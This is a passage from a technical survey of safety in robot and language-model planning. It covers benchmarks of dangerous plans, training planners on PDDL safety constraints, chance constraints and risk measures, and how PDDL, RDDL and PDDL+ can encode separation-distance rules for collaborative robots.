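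- **Feasibility (F)** is the share of tasks for which the plan is executable and reaches the goal.
- **Safety (S)** is the share for which it also triggers no danger.
- **Safety intention (SI)** is the share of plans that avoid danger whether or not they are executable.

Safety intention separates impossible steps from harmful ones. Before each action, the checker changes the state so that the action's preconditions hold, then applies the effects and tests whether the danger counter rises.

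The best planner was Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, which failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks. The paper's abstract gives its rate of dangerous plans as 28.3%, while the main text gives 28.7%. The difference equals the 0.4% of tasks with no valid plan, so 28.3% is probably the share of dangerous plans and 28.7% the share of tasks not completed safely. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best safety score, but nearly a fifth of its feasible plans were dangerous.

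#### Planning ability and danger avoidance

Across all 23 models, S ≈ F × SI, with R² = 0.99. Part of this fit follows from the definitions. If all of a model's plans are feasible, S equals SI, and if none are, both sides are zero. Models with only some feasible plans are a better test. The table compares F × SI with the actual safety score for a selection of models, in percent.

| Model | F | SI | F × SI | S |
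|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 high | 99.5 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 56.3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 93.0 | 50.3 | 46.8 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2 | 47.2 | 25.1 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5 | 52.0 | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 51.4 | 46.4 | 23.8 | 19.0 |

The product is too high for all ten models in the middle of the range, and too high by half for Qwen3-Coder. These models' feasible plans are therefore more dangerous than their plans in general. This may be because a safe plan typically takes one more action than an unsafe one, which gives a weak planner another chance to make a mistake.

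The broader conclusion is better supported. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasibility but only 4.5 points in safety intention. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Once almost all plans work, any further improvement in safety has to come from recognising danger. Three proprietary reasoning models were much better at this than the rest, scoring between 71% and 81% on safety intention, but their developers have not published enough about their training to explain why.

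Safety intention is a questionable measure for the weakest models. The checker skips any action that is not in the planning model, so a plan made entirely of invented actions triggers no danger and counts as safe. Llama-3.2-3B scored 41.4% on safety intention while producing feasible plans for 0.5% of tasks, and some of that score may come from plans that do nothing. The researchers report that across 110,001 model-task pairs, safety intention never disagreed with the actual result for a feasible plan. But the two should agree anyway, because a feasible plan has no preconditions for the checker to repair. Their manual inspection of 50 sampled plans is more informative, and it matched the automatic label every time.

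#### Breaches of norms and damage to bystanders

DESPITE also includes what it calls normative dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or breaking a social norm. In one task, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. Tasks with normative dangers need shorter plans than those with physical dangers, 4.3 actions on average against 5.2, yet models were more likely to miss the danger. When seven models were tested on all 12,279 tasks, those with normative dangers made up 18.4% of the tasks that all seven completed safely and 40.0% of the tasks that none did. On the harder tasks, GPT-5 was safe in 86.9% of those with physical dangers and 63.5% of those with normative ones.

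The researchers attribute this to what a robot can observe. Sensors can detect the effects of a collision or a spill, but not consent or good timing. Once an author has a fluent for "a service is in progress", a normative rule is no harder to write than a rule about knives. Agreeing on the rule may be harder. Tasks based on the social norms database required the most subjective judgment, and human reviewers rejected more of them, so some of the models' "errors" may reflect reasonable disagreement about a norm.

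Damage to things outside the task was also easy to miss. At least one model produced an unsafe plan for 74.1% of tasks that endangered nearby objects or the surroundings, compared with 65.2% of tasks that endangered people.

Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to each of 50 tasks lowered the average safety score by 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still produced feasible plans for nearly all the tasks, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points. A real kitchen offers many more irrelevant actions than a benchmark task, so the published scores may be optimistic.

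The researchers acknowledge that DESPITE's formalism "cannot represent, for example, probabilistic outcomes or continuous dynamics". It therefore cannot represent a robot that drops the knife one time in fifty or one that swings it too fast.

### Training planners to obey stated rules

If the author writes the safety rule down, a language model can learn to follow it. *SafeGen-LLM*, from February 2026, uses PDDL3 constraints in four simple domains, including stacking blocks and loading cars onto a ferry. One constraint forbids ever placing a block on a fragile one. The conventional planner OPTIC solved the training problems, and the plan checker VAL confirmed the solutions. The language model first learned to imitate these plans. It then wrote several plans for each problem and was rewarded based on the checker's results.

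Before training, Qwen3-14B solved at most 2% of the 50 test problems in each domain. Afterwards, it solved between 88% and 100%, and it broke a safety rule in at most one problem per domain. In a test on a robot arm, blocks collided under a plan that ignored a rule about stacking order, but not under the trained model's plan. This does not show that the language model is a safer planner than a conventional one, because the conventional planner in the simulated version of this comparison used PDDL 2, which cannot express such a rule.

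Speed is a better argument for language models. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, GPT-5.2 solved all the problems in two sets of 48 large ones, while OPTIC solved 46% of one set and 65% of the other.

SLoSa, from October 2026, trains small models that can run on a robot's own computer. Xu and colleagues noticed that a model learns little from a constraint that the obvious plan already satisfies, so they kept only problems in which the constraint ruled out the original plan but left another one possible. The comparison below uses Qwen3-4B trained only by imitation.

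| Training plans | Reached the goal | Share of those that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Half with constraints that change the plan | 56.0% | 5.4% |
| All with constraints that change the plan | 59.5% | 0.8% |

The same principle applies to testing a planner, because a test can't show whether the planner obeys a safety rule if the rule never changes its plans.

After the full training, the three small models solved between 70.5% and 76.0% of the 200 test problems. Xu and colleagues also tested two much larger models without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which solved 26.5% and 31.0%. These two models are newer than those in the DESPITE study, but the results are weak evidence about their safety, because the checker tests preconditions before safety rules and stops at the first kind of error it finds. It found a precondition violation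 in 146 of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans (73%) and a safety violation in one (0.5%), and it never tested those 146 plans for safety. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably lowered their scores.

Some of SLoSa's "safety" constraints have little to do with harm. For example, in one household task, the robot must put a laptop on the table before a clock. This is a fair test of whether a planner follows instructions about order.

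A verified plan can still fail when a robot carries it out. In a robot-arm experiment, the checker accepted 36 plans from two versions of the trained model as satisfying their constraints. The arm failed to carry out nine of them because it placed blocks inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. Xu and colleagues state that their results do not cover errors in perception or movement, or physical risks missing from the model.

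### When "unsafe" means "impossible"

SafeInferCom, also from October 2026, checks a language model's plan while the model is still reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and has it write out the plan so far, which VAL then checks. If the plan is valid, the system stops and uses it. If the plan is incomplete but has no errors, the model continues. If the checker labels the plan "unsafe", the model receives an explanation of the error. After three similar errors in a row, the system prompts the model to rethink its approach.

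This was useful because the models often found good plans and then abandoned them. In an elevator domain called Miconic, a model with 32 billion parameters had already found a valid plan in 84.4% of the cases where its final answer was wrong. It also often failed to detect its own mistakes, and revised only 37% of the plans that the checker labelled unsafe. Across five domains and 500 problems, SafeInferCom raised the model's success rate from 82.8% to 93.2%, and allowing up to three complete attempts raised it to 98.4%.

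However, Xu and colleagues note that in these standard planning problems, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's precondition did not hold. In the elevator domain, for example, a plan is unsafe if it lets a passenger board on a floor where they are not waiting. The experiments therefore show that the method helps models write executable plans, but provide little evidence that it prevents harm. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved all 500 problems, so SafeInferCom is more relevant where a program can check plans but no ready-made planner exists, as in the household simulator VirtualHome. There it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 34% to 52%.

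### Letting a language model write the rule

Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi Xuan instead use a language model to translate a person's instructions into PDDL, and a conventional planner then finds a plan that satisfies the safety constraints. Martinez Suñé presented the approach in an online talk on 9 January 2025, according to the invitation by Lummis (2024), *GS AI Seminar January 2025*, and the recording was announced on LessWrong in February 2026. The abstract of *Using PDDL Planning to Ensure Safety in LLM-based Agents* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars) reports that the method ensured safety even when the researchers altered the inputs or attacked the system, but gives no figures.

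The experiments appear to belong to SafePlanBench, a project that generates problems about a robot carrying objects between rooms. Martinez Suñé has since reported in *SafePlanBench* that the benchmark in its original form is no longer the main focus, and the work has moved towards safety guarantees for language-model agents more generally.

This approach uses each program for what it does well, but the planner can enforce only the rule it receives. The DESPITE paper cites a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made such translations. Software could read 96.1% of the PDDL translations and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better, but errors of meaning remain harder to detect than errors of syntax. If the owner says "within a child's reach" and the translation covers only tables, the planner can prove that its plan obeys the translated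 rule even if the robot leaves the knife on a chair.

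## Limits on the probability of harm

A rule such as `always` either holds in a plan or fails. When actions have chance outcomes, "never touch the person" can leave the planner with no valid plan, because one unlucky outcome is enough to break the rule. Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016) explain in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* why hard caps on resources such as fuel or time usually fail for the same reason. If a policy can return to a state it has already visited, for instance by retrying a failed grasp, it has some chance of exceeding any given number of steps. A gripper that fails 3% of the time fails five times in a row about once in 40 million tries, so no battery is certain to last. Similarly, a robot that works next to someone who might step forward can't be certain to avoid contact. The owner therefore has to decide how much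 risk to accept and give that figure to the planner.

### Penalties, limits and averages

Suppose the robot is two cells from the person and has two ways to move closer. A fast advance costs 1, which could be a second of time, and causes contact with probability 0.1. A slow advance costs 3 and causes contact with probability 0.01. The owner accepts a contact probability of 0.05. (The earlier limit of one in a thousand would rule out both.)

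A penalty makes harm a cost like any other. If the penalty for contact is K, the expected cost is 1 + 0.1K for the fast advance and 3 + 0.01K for the slow one.

| Penalty K | Fast | Slow | Planner's choice | Probability of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.10 | Fast | 0.10 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 3.20 | Fast | 0.10 |
| 22.2 | 3.22 | 3.22 | Either | 0.10 or 0.01 |
| 25 | 3.50 | 3.25 | Slow | 0.01 |
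| 100 | 11.00 | 4.00 | Slow | 0.01 |

The planner always goes fast if the penalty is below 2/0.09 ≈ 22.2 and always goes slow if it is above that. No penalty makes it accept a probability of harm of exactly 0.05, the limit. The threshold also depends on the other costs. If the slow advance cost 2 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 11.1, and a penalty of 15 would make the planner go slow instead of fast. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, warn that penalties can produce policies that are too cautious or too risky, depending on the numbers chosen.

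A chance constraint instead puts an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the planner looks for the lowest-cost policy within that bound. Let q be the probability that the robot goes fast. The constraint is

0.1q + 0.01(1 − q) ≤ 0.05

so q can be at most 0.04/0.09 ≈ 0.444. The expected cost, q + 3(1 − q), falls as q rises, so the best policy goes fast with probability 0.444 and has an expected cost of 2.11.

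The owner could also bound the expected amount of harm, such as the average number of contacts per run. If the run ends at the first contact, this average equals the probability of contact and the two bounds agree, but otherwise they can differ a lot. A robot that bumps someone ten times in 1% of its runs has a contact probability of 0.01 but averages 0.1 contacts per run, so it meets a chance constraint of 0.05 but fails a bound of 0.05 on the average. If the author instead measures severity and counts a bruise as 0.05, a robot that bruises someone once on every run meets a bound of 0.05 on average severity.

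Unlike a penalty, a limit gives the planner no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. In the example, the planner raises the chance of contact from 0.01 to 0.05 to save 0.89 seconds on average. An author can avoid this by using both a limit and a penalty. With a penalty of 30 as well as the limit, the planner chooses the slow advance, and the limit doesn't affect the choice.

### Is it acceptable to randomise?

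A robot that follows the constrained policy in effect chooses its speed at random before each approach, with fixed odds. Over 1,000 approaches, it goes fast about 444 times and causes about 50 contacts. The policy is fair in the sense that everyone faces the same risk of 0.05 before the robot chooses. But when it chooses to go fast, the person it approaches faces a risk of 0.1, twice the limit, even though the robot could have gone slowly.

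A policy can meet its limits on average and still break one of them on every trip. Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, give the example of a journey with limits of 5 on both fuel and time. The slow option uses 1 unit of fuel and 7 of time, and the fast option uses 9 of fuel and 2 of time. The cheapest policy goes slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4, which averages 4.2 units of fuel and 5 of time, but every slow trip exceeds the time limit and every fast trip exceeds the fuel limit. A medium option meets both limits but costs more money, and Schmalz and Trevizan say people often prefer it in practice.

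They add that random choices can be ethically problematic in medicine, that aviation regulations may forbid them, and that they make it harder to hold someone accountable. Trevizan and colleagues mention that people need to understand and trust policies, and that agents that randomise may fail to coordinate. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022), which deals with aircraft operations, considers only deterministic policies for similar reasons.

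Requiring a deterministic policy makes planning harder. If a model lists all its states, a planner can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is always fast. In the example of the robot and the person, the best deterministic policy is to go slowly, which takes 3 seconds. That seems a better default for physical safety, since randomising saves the owner 0.89 seconds but puts someone else at extra risk.

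### Planning with constraints

Trevizan and colleagues work with constrained stochastic shortest path problems, which are MDPs with a starting state and a goal. The planner minimises one expected cost while keeping the expected totals of other costs below given bounds. For the robot, the main cost is time, and a second cost counts contacts.

The standard method turns such a problem into a linear program, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times that the robot takes each action in each state. For our single decision, the program is:

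```
minimise    1*fast + 3*slow
subject to  fast + slow = 1
            0.1*fast + 0.01*slow <= 0.05
            fast >= 0,  slow >= 0
```

The solution is fast = 0.444 and slow = 0.556. In larger problems, the limit on harm is still one extra line, but further equations require the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal.

A full linear program includes every state the robot could reach. i-dual, an algorithm by Trevizan and colleagues, starts with a small program around the initial state and adds only the states that the current best policy leads to. They tested it on a version of Exploding Blocksworld with a limit on the expected number of exploded blocks. On a problem with five blocks and a limit of 0.10, i-dual took about ten seconds and covered 3,466 states, while the full program took 849 seconds and covered 342,650. Within 30 minutes, i-dual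 solved eight of the nine problems and the full program solved two. But the full program was faster on elevator problems with one elevator, which have fewer states.

The limits in these tests were the lowest for which a solution existed, to two decimal places, and ranged from 0.01 to 0.91 exploded blocks. They therefore test the algorithm under tight constraints but do not indicate how much risk is acceptable. The model still contains a penalty, because reaching a dead end adds 1,000 to every cost, including the count of exploded blocks. With a limit of 0.10, a policy may reach a dead end at most once in 10,000 runs on average.

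Penalties also turn out to be a good way to compute constrained policies. In *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025), a program called CARL tries out different penalties. Each one gives an ordinary problem without constraints, which existing planners can solve quickly. For a penalty K and a limit of 0.05, CARL computes

L(K) = min(1 + 0.1K, 3 + 0.01K) − 0.05K

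and searches for the K that makes L(K) largest. In this example, that is K = 22.2, where the two actions tie, and L(K) is then 2.11, exactly the cost of the best constrained policy. CARL then mixes the tied policies in the proportions that meet the limit. It solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, while the best earlier methods solved 808.

### Can PPDDL or RDDL express the limit?

PPDDL can express the robot's actions and the goal of minimising the probability of contact, but it can't express "minimise time, provided that the probability of contact is at most 0.05". Trevizan and colleagues had to extend PPDDL with additional costs and bounds. RDDL can't express this constraint either, because its formulas, preconditions and invariants each apply to a single step of a single run, while a probability limit applies to all possible runs together. An author can define contact in RDDL, but has to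 give the planner the 0.05 limit separately.

There is a stricter rule that both languages can express. The author adds a fluent that works like a budget, from which each action spends its own probability of contact. In RDDL, its formula is:

```
risk-spent' = risk-spent + [if (fast) then 0.1
                            else if (slow) then 0.01
                            else 0];
```

The action preconditions then include:

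```
fast => (risk-spent + 0.1 <= 0.05);
slow => (risk-spent + 0.01 <= 0.05);
```

If no run can accumulate more than 0.05 of risk, the overall probability of contact cannot exceed 0.05. In this example, the rule bans the fast advance and allows at most five slow ones. It also prevents the robot from offsetting a high risk in one run with a low risk in another. However, the author has to work out each action's risk by hand for every situation. If the floor is wet and the author has entered the risk for a dry floor, the robot will exceed the limit without warning.

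### Probabilities in temporal logic

Younes's 2003 proposal for extending PDDL would have made such limits part of the language. Its goals are formulas in a temporal logic with probabilities, which researchers already used for model checking. The owner's limit becomes

Pr≥0.95(□ ¬contact)

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". Other goals in the proposal use "until" (U) and "eventually" (◊). For example, Pr≥0.9(◊≤5 office) requires the robot to reach the office within five time units with probability at least 0.9.

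Younes's example of a safety constraint, Pr≥0.9(¬wet U office), says that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot should stay dry until it reaches the office. In another of his examples, each of a robot's moves succeeds with probability 0.9, and if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella, each move also makes it wet with probability 0.9. In the rain without an umbrella, this robot usually arrives wet but still satisfies the constraint, because "until" requires it to be dry only before it reaches the office. Getting wet during the move that takes it there is allowed. The probability p that ¬wet U office holds is 0.9 for arriving on the first move, plus 0.1 × 0.1 × p for failing to arrive but staying dry and trying again. This gives p = 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91.

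To require a dry arrival, the specification has to be Pr≥0.9(¬wet U (office ∧ ¬wet)). The probability of a dry arrival is only 0.09/0.99 ≈ 0.09. "No contact until the robot is beside the person" also fails to rule out contact on the last move, which might both bring the robot to the person and hit them.

Baumgartner, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2018), in *Heuristic Search Planning With Multi-Objective Probabilistic LTL Constraints*, let an author attach a range of probabilities to each of several such rules. In one test problem, the robots Wall-e and Eve move around a corridor with rooms. They must meet with probability at least 0.5, and once they meet, they must stay together. Wall-e must also avoid visiting any room twice, except possibly the last, with probability at least 0.8.

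The planner extends the state with a memory of how far each rule has been satisfied or broken. Wall-e's memory, for instance, must include the rooms it has already visited. Each rule also has its own cost, and the planner adds 1 to it when a run reaches the goal and has satisfied the rule. The expected value of that cost is the probability of satisfying the rule, so the problem becomes a constrained shortest path problem.

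This approach solved problems that were too large for Prism, an established model checker. One reason is that Prism first builds a complete deterministic automaton for each rule. For the rule about revisiting rooms in the five-room problem, that automaton has 2,857 states, compared with 48 in the planner's more compact one. Baumgartner and colleagues later corrected the paper because its theorem on worst-case running time was wrong. They say the error doesn't affect the experiments or the proofs that the method finds correct policies.

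The rules are separate from the description of the actions, which is written in a probabilistic version of the SAS+ notation. PDDL3's constraints field would be a natural place for them, but neither PPDDL1.0 nor RDDL has an equivalent. The method also evaluates a run as if its last state continued forever, so the rules don't cover accidents after the robot reaches its goal, such as dropping the tray on someone's foot.

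### When the robot can't see the state

*RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) adds chance constraints to POMDPs. It uses a policy's "execution risk", the probability that the robot will violate a safety constraint at some point from now on. Two slow advances, each with a contact risk of 0.01, have an execution risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. If a robot leans on someone for ten steps, execution risk counts one violation, whereas an expected number of steps in contact would count all ten steps.

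Their algorithm, RAO*, finds the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. Fixing the number of steps avoids the undecidability of planning without a step limit. RAO* uses lower bounds on the execution risk to discard dangerous branches early. Suppose a sensor reading occurs with probability 0.2, and the robot will then cause contact with probability at least 0.3 under a given plan. That branch alone adds at least 0.06 to the total risk, so if the risk limit is below 0.06, the planner can reject the plan without examining what happens after other readings. Santana and colleagues tested RAO* on restoring power after a failure and on autonomous science agents.

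RDDL can describe the robot's movements and its faulty sensor, but the limit on the probability of harm again has to be given to the planner separately. PPDDL can't describe the sensor.

When a single limit on the probability of harm covers the whole run, the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, say this dependence is why planners have struggled with large problems.

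This dependence can have disturbing results. Suppose that nobody is in the room on half of the robot's deliveries. If the robot always goes fast, its overall probability of contact is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which meets the limit. But whenever someone *is* in the room, that person faces a risk of 0.1. The empty rooms offset this extra risk in the overall probability, even though the robot made no random choice. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In its example, the limit on expected cost is 5. At a later point, before any cost has arisen, the optimal policy chooses an action with a cost of 8 although another action would stay within the limit. The paper attributes the fault to how the problem is defined, so a better algorithm would not help. The owner has to apply the limit again at later points in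 the run, for instance each time the robot meets someone.

Recent planners handle larger problems, but their guarantees differ. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the current belief, then uses the estimate to rule out risky actions during the search. In tests on aircraft collision avoidance and underground carbon dioxide storage, the method reached a target level of safety without the need to tune a penalty. However, the safety of the search is limited by the accuracy of the network's estimates.

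*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that guarantees success with a chosen probability even if the robot's exact dynamics are unknown. This probability is an average over randomly drawn planning problems. A robot with a 95% guarantee could always be safe in 19 out of 20 rooms and fail every time in the twentieth.

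A chance constraint also treats every outcome as either safe or dangerous, so a light touch counts the same as a broken arm. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.01 to being in contact with someone, where contact has a cost of 100 and no contact has a cost of zero. The expected cost is 1. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of cases include the whole 1% with contact, so the CVaR is 0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20.

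The method applies this calculation at each step, so existing POMDP planners can use it by changing only how they compute costs. An author could give the severity of each injury in an RDDL reward formula and leave the calculation to the planner. But for a rare harm with a fixed cost, as in this example, the method only multiplies the penalty by 1/α. The owner still can't use it to require a contact probability of at most 0.05.

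### Preconditions on belief

A careful owner might add the rule "advance only if you are 99% sure that the way is clear". This rule refers to what the robot believes. In a planning language, an ordinary precondition for advancing, such as "the way is clear", refers to the actual state, which the robot may not know.

Treating a condition for safety as a condition for an action to work can make a model dangerously optimistic. In Younes's proposal, a robot may attempt an action whose precondition is false, but the attempt has no effect. He chose this rule with partial observability in mind, since a robot that can't fully observe the state can't always tell which actions are possible. The rule makes sense for opening a locked door. But if "the way is clear" is a precondition of advancing, a robot that tries to drive at a person stays where it is in the model. The planner will therefore treat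 the attempt as harmless, and the real robot will hit the person.

In RDDL, an author can work around this by making the belief itself a fluent. Suppose a detector raises an alarm with probability 0.9 if someone is in the way and 0.05 if nobody is. The fluent `sure` is the robot's degree of belief that the way is clear:

```
sure' = if (alarm)
        then 0.05*sure / (0.05*sure + 0.90*(1 - sure))
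        else 0.95*sure / (0.95*sure + 0.10*(1 - sure));
```

The precondition is then `advance => (sure >= 0.99)`. A robot that starts out 80% sure becomes 97.4% sure after one reading without an alarm and 99.7% sure after a second, so it needs two such readings before it may advance. This assumes that the person does not move and that the detector's errors are independent.

This is manageable for a single yes-or-no fact, but if the person could be at any of twenty distances, the author needs twenty such fluents and has to derive their formulas by hand. The detector's error rates also appear in the formulas for both `alarm` and `sure`. If someone updates only one formula after a new test, the robot's belief no longer matches the modelled sensor.

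The probabilistic situation calculus includes the degree of belief as a term of the language, so a modeller can write Bel(clear, s) ≥ 0.99 directly. If the sensor's error rates change, the belief changes with them. ALLEGRO programs can test such conditions, but the situation calculus lacks a fast general-purpose planner that takes them as input and finds a policy.

Wang and colleagues offer a planner for a narrower class of rules. The user specifies which beliefs count as safe and which count as reaching the goal. For example, a robot picking up a cup should end up more than 80% sure that it is holding the cup, and the probability it assigns to a collision must stay below 20%. The planner searches for a policy that meets these conditions within a fixed number of steps, whatever the robot observes. As with chance constraints, the thresholds are separate from the description of the actions.

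Wang and colleagues argue that this gives better guarantees than a chance constraint, because it covers every possible sequence of observations and not only the average. It does prevent the robot from offsetting extra risk elsewhere with the low risk in empty rooms. But it can reject a policy that meets the chance constraint. Suppose the robot makes a slow advance from distance 2, with a contact risk of 0.01, and the range sensor from the earlier examples then reads 0. That reading is far more likely to be a sensor error than a collision, but it raises the degree of belief in contact to 0.008/0.107 ≈ 0.075. If the threshold is 0.05, the planner must reject the slow advance because this reading is possible.

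A robot can follow the 99% rule at every step and still exceed the risk that the owner accepted for the whole run. If it is exactly 99% sure before each of ten advances, and hits someone whenever it is wrong, the probability of contact is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, almost twice the accepted risk.

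## Speed, distance and continuous time

A robot that is 99% sure the way is clear can still be driving too fast to stop if it is wrong. Machine-safety rules therefore combine distance with speed and braking, and apply at every moment. The best-known rule for industrial robots that share a workspace with people is a good test of what planning languages can express.

### The protective separation distance

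The rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, incorporates most of that specification. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the distance formulas are now in Annex L, a binding part of the standard.

Under this rule, the robot has to stay far enough from a person that it can stop before they touch. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the required distance as a sum of six terms:

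S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table's example is a robot that drives at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the constant used when nobody measures the person's speed. The other values are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
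| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | How far the robot travels while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a hand, say, can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.10 |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | Assumed | 0.05 |
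| S_p | Required distance | Sum | 1.24 |

More than half of the distance is for the person's own walking. If the robot always brakes at the same rate, a higher speed also lengthens the stopping time, which gives the person longer to walk. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the required distance is

0.51 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

or 2.27 metres at 2 m/s.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical robot cell, in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows proportionally as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field.

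The standard applies to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not govern a household robot carrying tea. It also includes an alternative to the separation rule, called power and force limiting, which permits contact if the impact is weak enough. The separation rule is still a useful test because it is precise and engineers already use it.

### Writing the rule in a planning language

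In RDDL, an author can make the speed a real-valued action fluent and write the rule as a precondition:

```
action-preconditions {
    (speed > 0) =>
        (distance >= 0.51 + 0.58*speed + 0.15*speed*speed);
};
```

Without the condition `speed > 0`, a robot would have no permitted action once someone walked within half a metre of it, because even standing still would break the rule.

PPDDL actions cannot take a number as a parameter, so the author needs a separate action for each speed. "Drive at 1 m/s" would have the precondition `(>= (distance) 1.24)`, and "drive at 0.5 m/s" would have `(>= (distance) 0.84)`. In the probabilistic situation calculus, the author can replace the fixed allowance for sensor error with a condition on the degree of belief, such as Bel(distance ≥ 1.14, s) ≥ 0.999. If the sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, and the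 robot has no other information about the distance, an allowance of 0.10 metres gives a degree of belief of only about 0.977. Reaching 0.999 requires an allowance of about 0.15 metres.

| Part of the rule | PPDDL | RDDL | Probabilistic situation calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | Fixed walking speed | Fixed or random speed | Fixed speed, or a belief about it |
| Robot's travel while reacting and braking | Author's own arithmetic | Author's own arithmetic | Author's own arithmetic |
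| Intrusion distance | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Position uncertainty | Constant | Constant, or random error in a reading | Constant, or a belief based on noisy readings |
| When the rule applies | Before each action | Once per step | In each situation, between actions |

All three languages can therefore represent the six terms in some form. They cannot derive the braking distance from a description of braking, so the modeller has to calculate it beforehand and enter the result. The last row shows a more serious limitation.

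### What happens between two checks

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s and its software checks a rule every 0.5 seconds, so the robot moves 1 metre between checks. If a forbidden zone extends from 1.2 to 1.8 metres along its path, the robot is outside the zone at the 1.0 and 2.0 metre checks, and the software misses the violation. If the checks stay 1 metre apart but start at a random point along the path, the software misses 40% of crossings.

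Checking every 0.3 seconds would catch every straight crossing, but only after the robot had entered the zone. It could miss a path that clips a corner of the zone for 5 centimetres, which takes 0.025 seconds. Any fixed interval between checks can miss a violation shorter than itself.

The author can instead treat the interval between checks as extra reaction time. If the robot moves at 1 m/s, it and the person can close 2.6 metres every second, so checking every half second adds 1.3 metres to the required distance, making it 2.54 metres. Checking 500 times a second adds only about 5 millimetres. A robot controller can run that fast, but a plan for a ten-minute task would need 300,000 steps.

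The problem also affects systems other than moving robots. Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, describe a solar-powered planetary lander whose battery must never fall below a safety threshold. In one plan, the charge falls to its minimum of about 20% at 2.95 hours after dawn, when the rising solar power matches the demand from the instruments. No activity starts or ends at that moment, so a planner that checked the battery only at the start and end of activities could miss a violation.

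### Actions that take time

PDDL 2.1 introduced durative actions, whose conditions can apply at the start, at the end or throughout. Here a robot that starts 3 metres from a person drives towards them for two seconds at 1 m/s:

```
(:durative-action drive
  :duration (= ?duration 2)
  :condition (over all (>= (gap) 1.24))
  :effect (at end (decrease (gap) 2)))
```

This is unsafe because the effect occurs only at the end of the drive. In the model, the gap stays at 3 metres for two seconds and then drops to 1 metre. The `over all` condition covers only the time between the start and the end, so the planner never checks it against the new value and accepts a drive that breaks the rule.

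PDDL 2.1 also allows continuous effects. If the effect is `(decrease (gap) (* #t 1))`, where `#t` is the time since the action began, the gap shrinks steadily. It falls below 1.24 metres after 1.76 seconds, so the planner has to reject the action.

Few researchers adopted continuous effects. Fox and Long, who designed PDDL 2.1, say its main weakness is that the planner has to control every change, so nothing can happen outside an action. To model a draining battery or a walking person, an author has to invent artificial actions and force the planner to schedule them at the right times. In one illustration, a lander plan with two real actions needs 28 artificial ones.

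### Processes and events in PDDL+

Fox and Long's remedy is PDDL+, which separates what the planner does from what the world does. An action happens when the planner chooses. A process changes numbers continuously for as long as its precondition holds. An event happens as soon as its precondition becomes true, whether or not that suits the planner. This model describes a robot braking in front of a person:

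```
(:action brake
  :precondition (driving)
  :effect (braking))

(:process approach
  :precondition (driving)
  :effect (decrease (gap) (* #t (v))))

(:process slow-down
  :precondition (and (driving) (braking))
  :effect (decrease (v) (* #t 3.33)))

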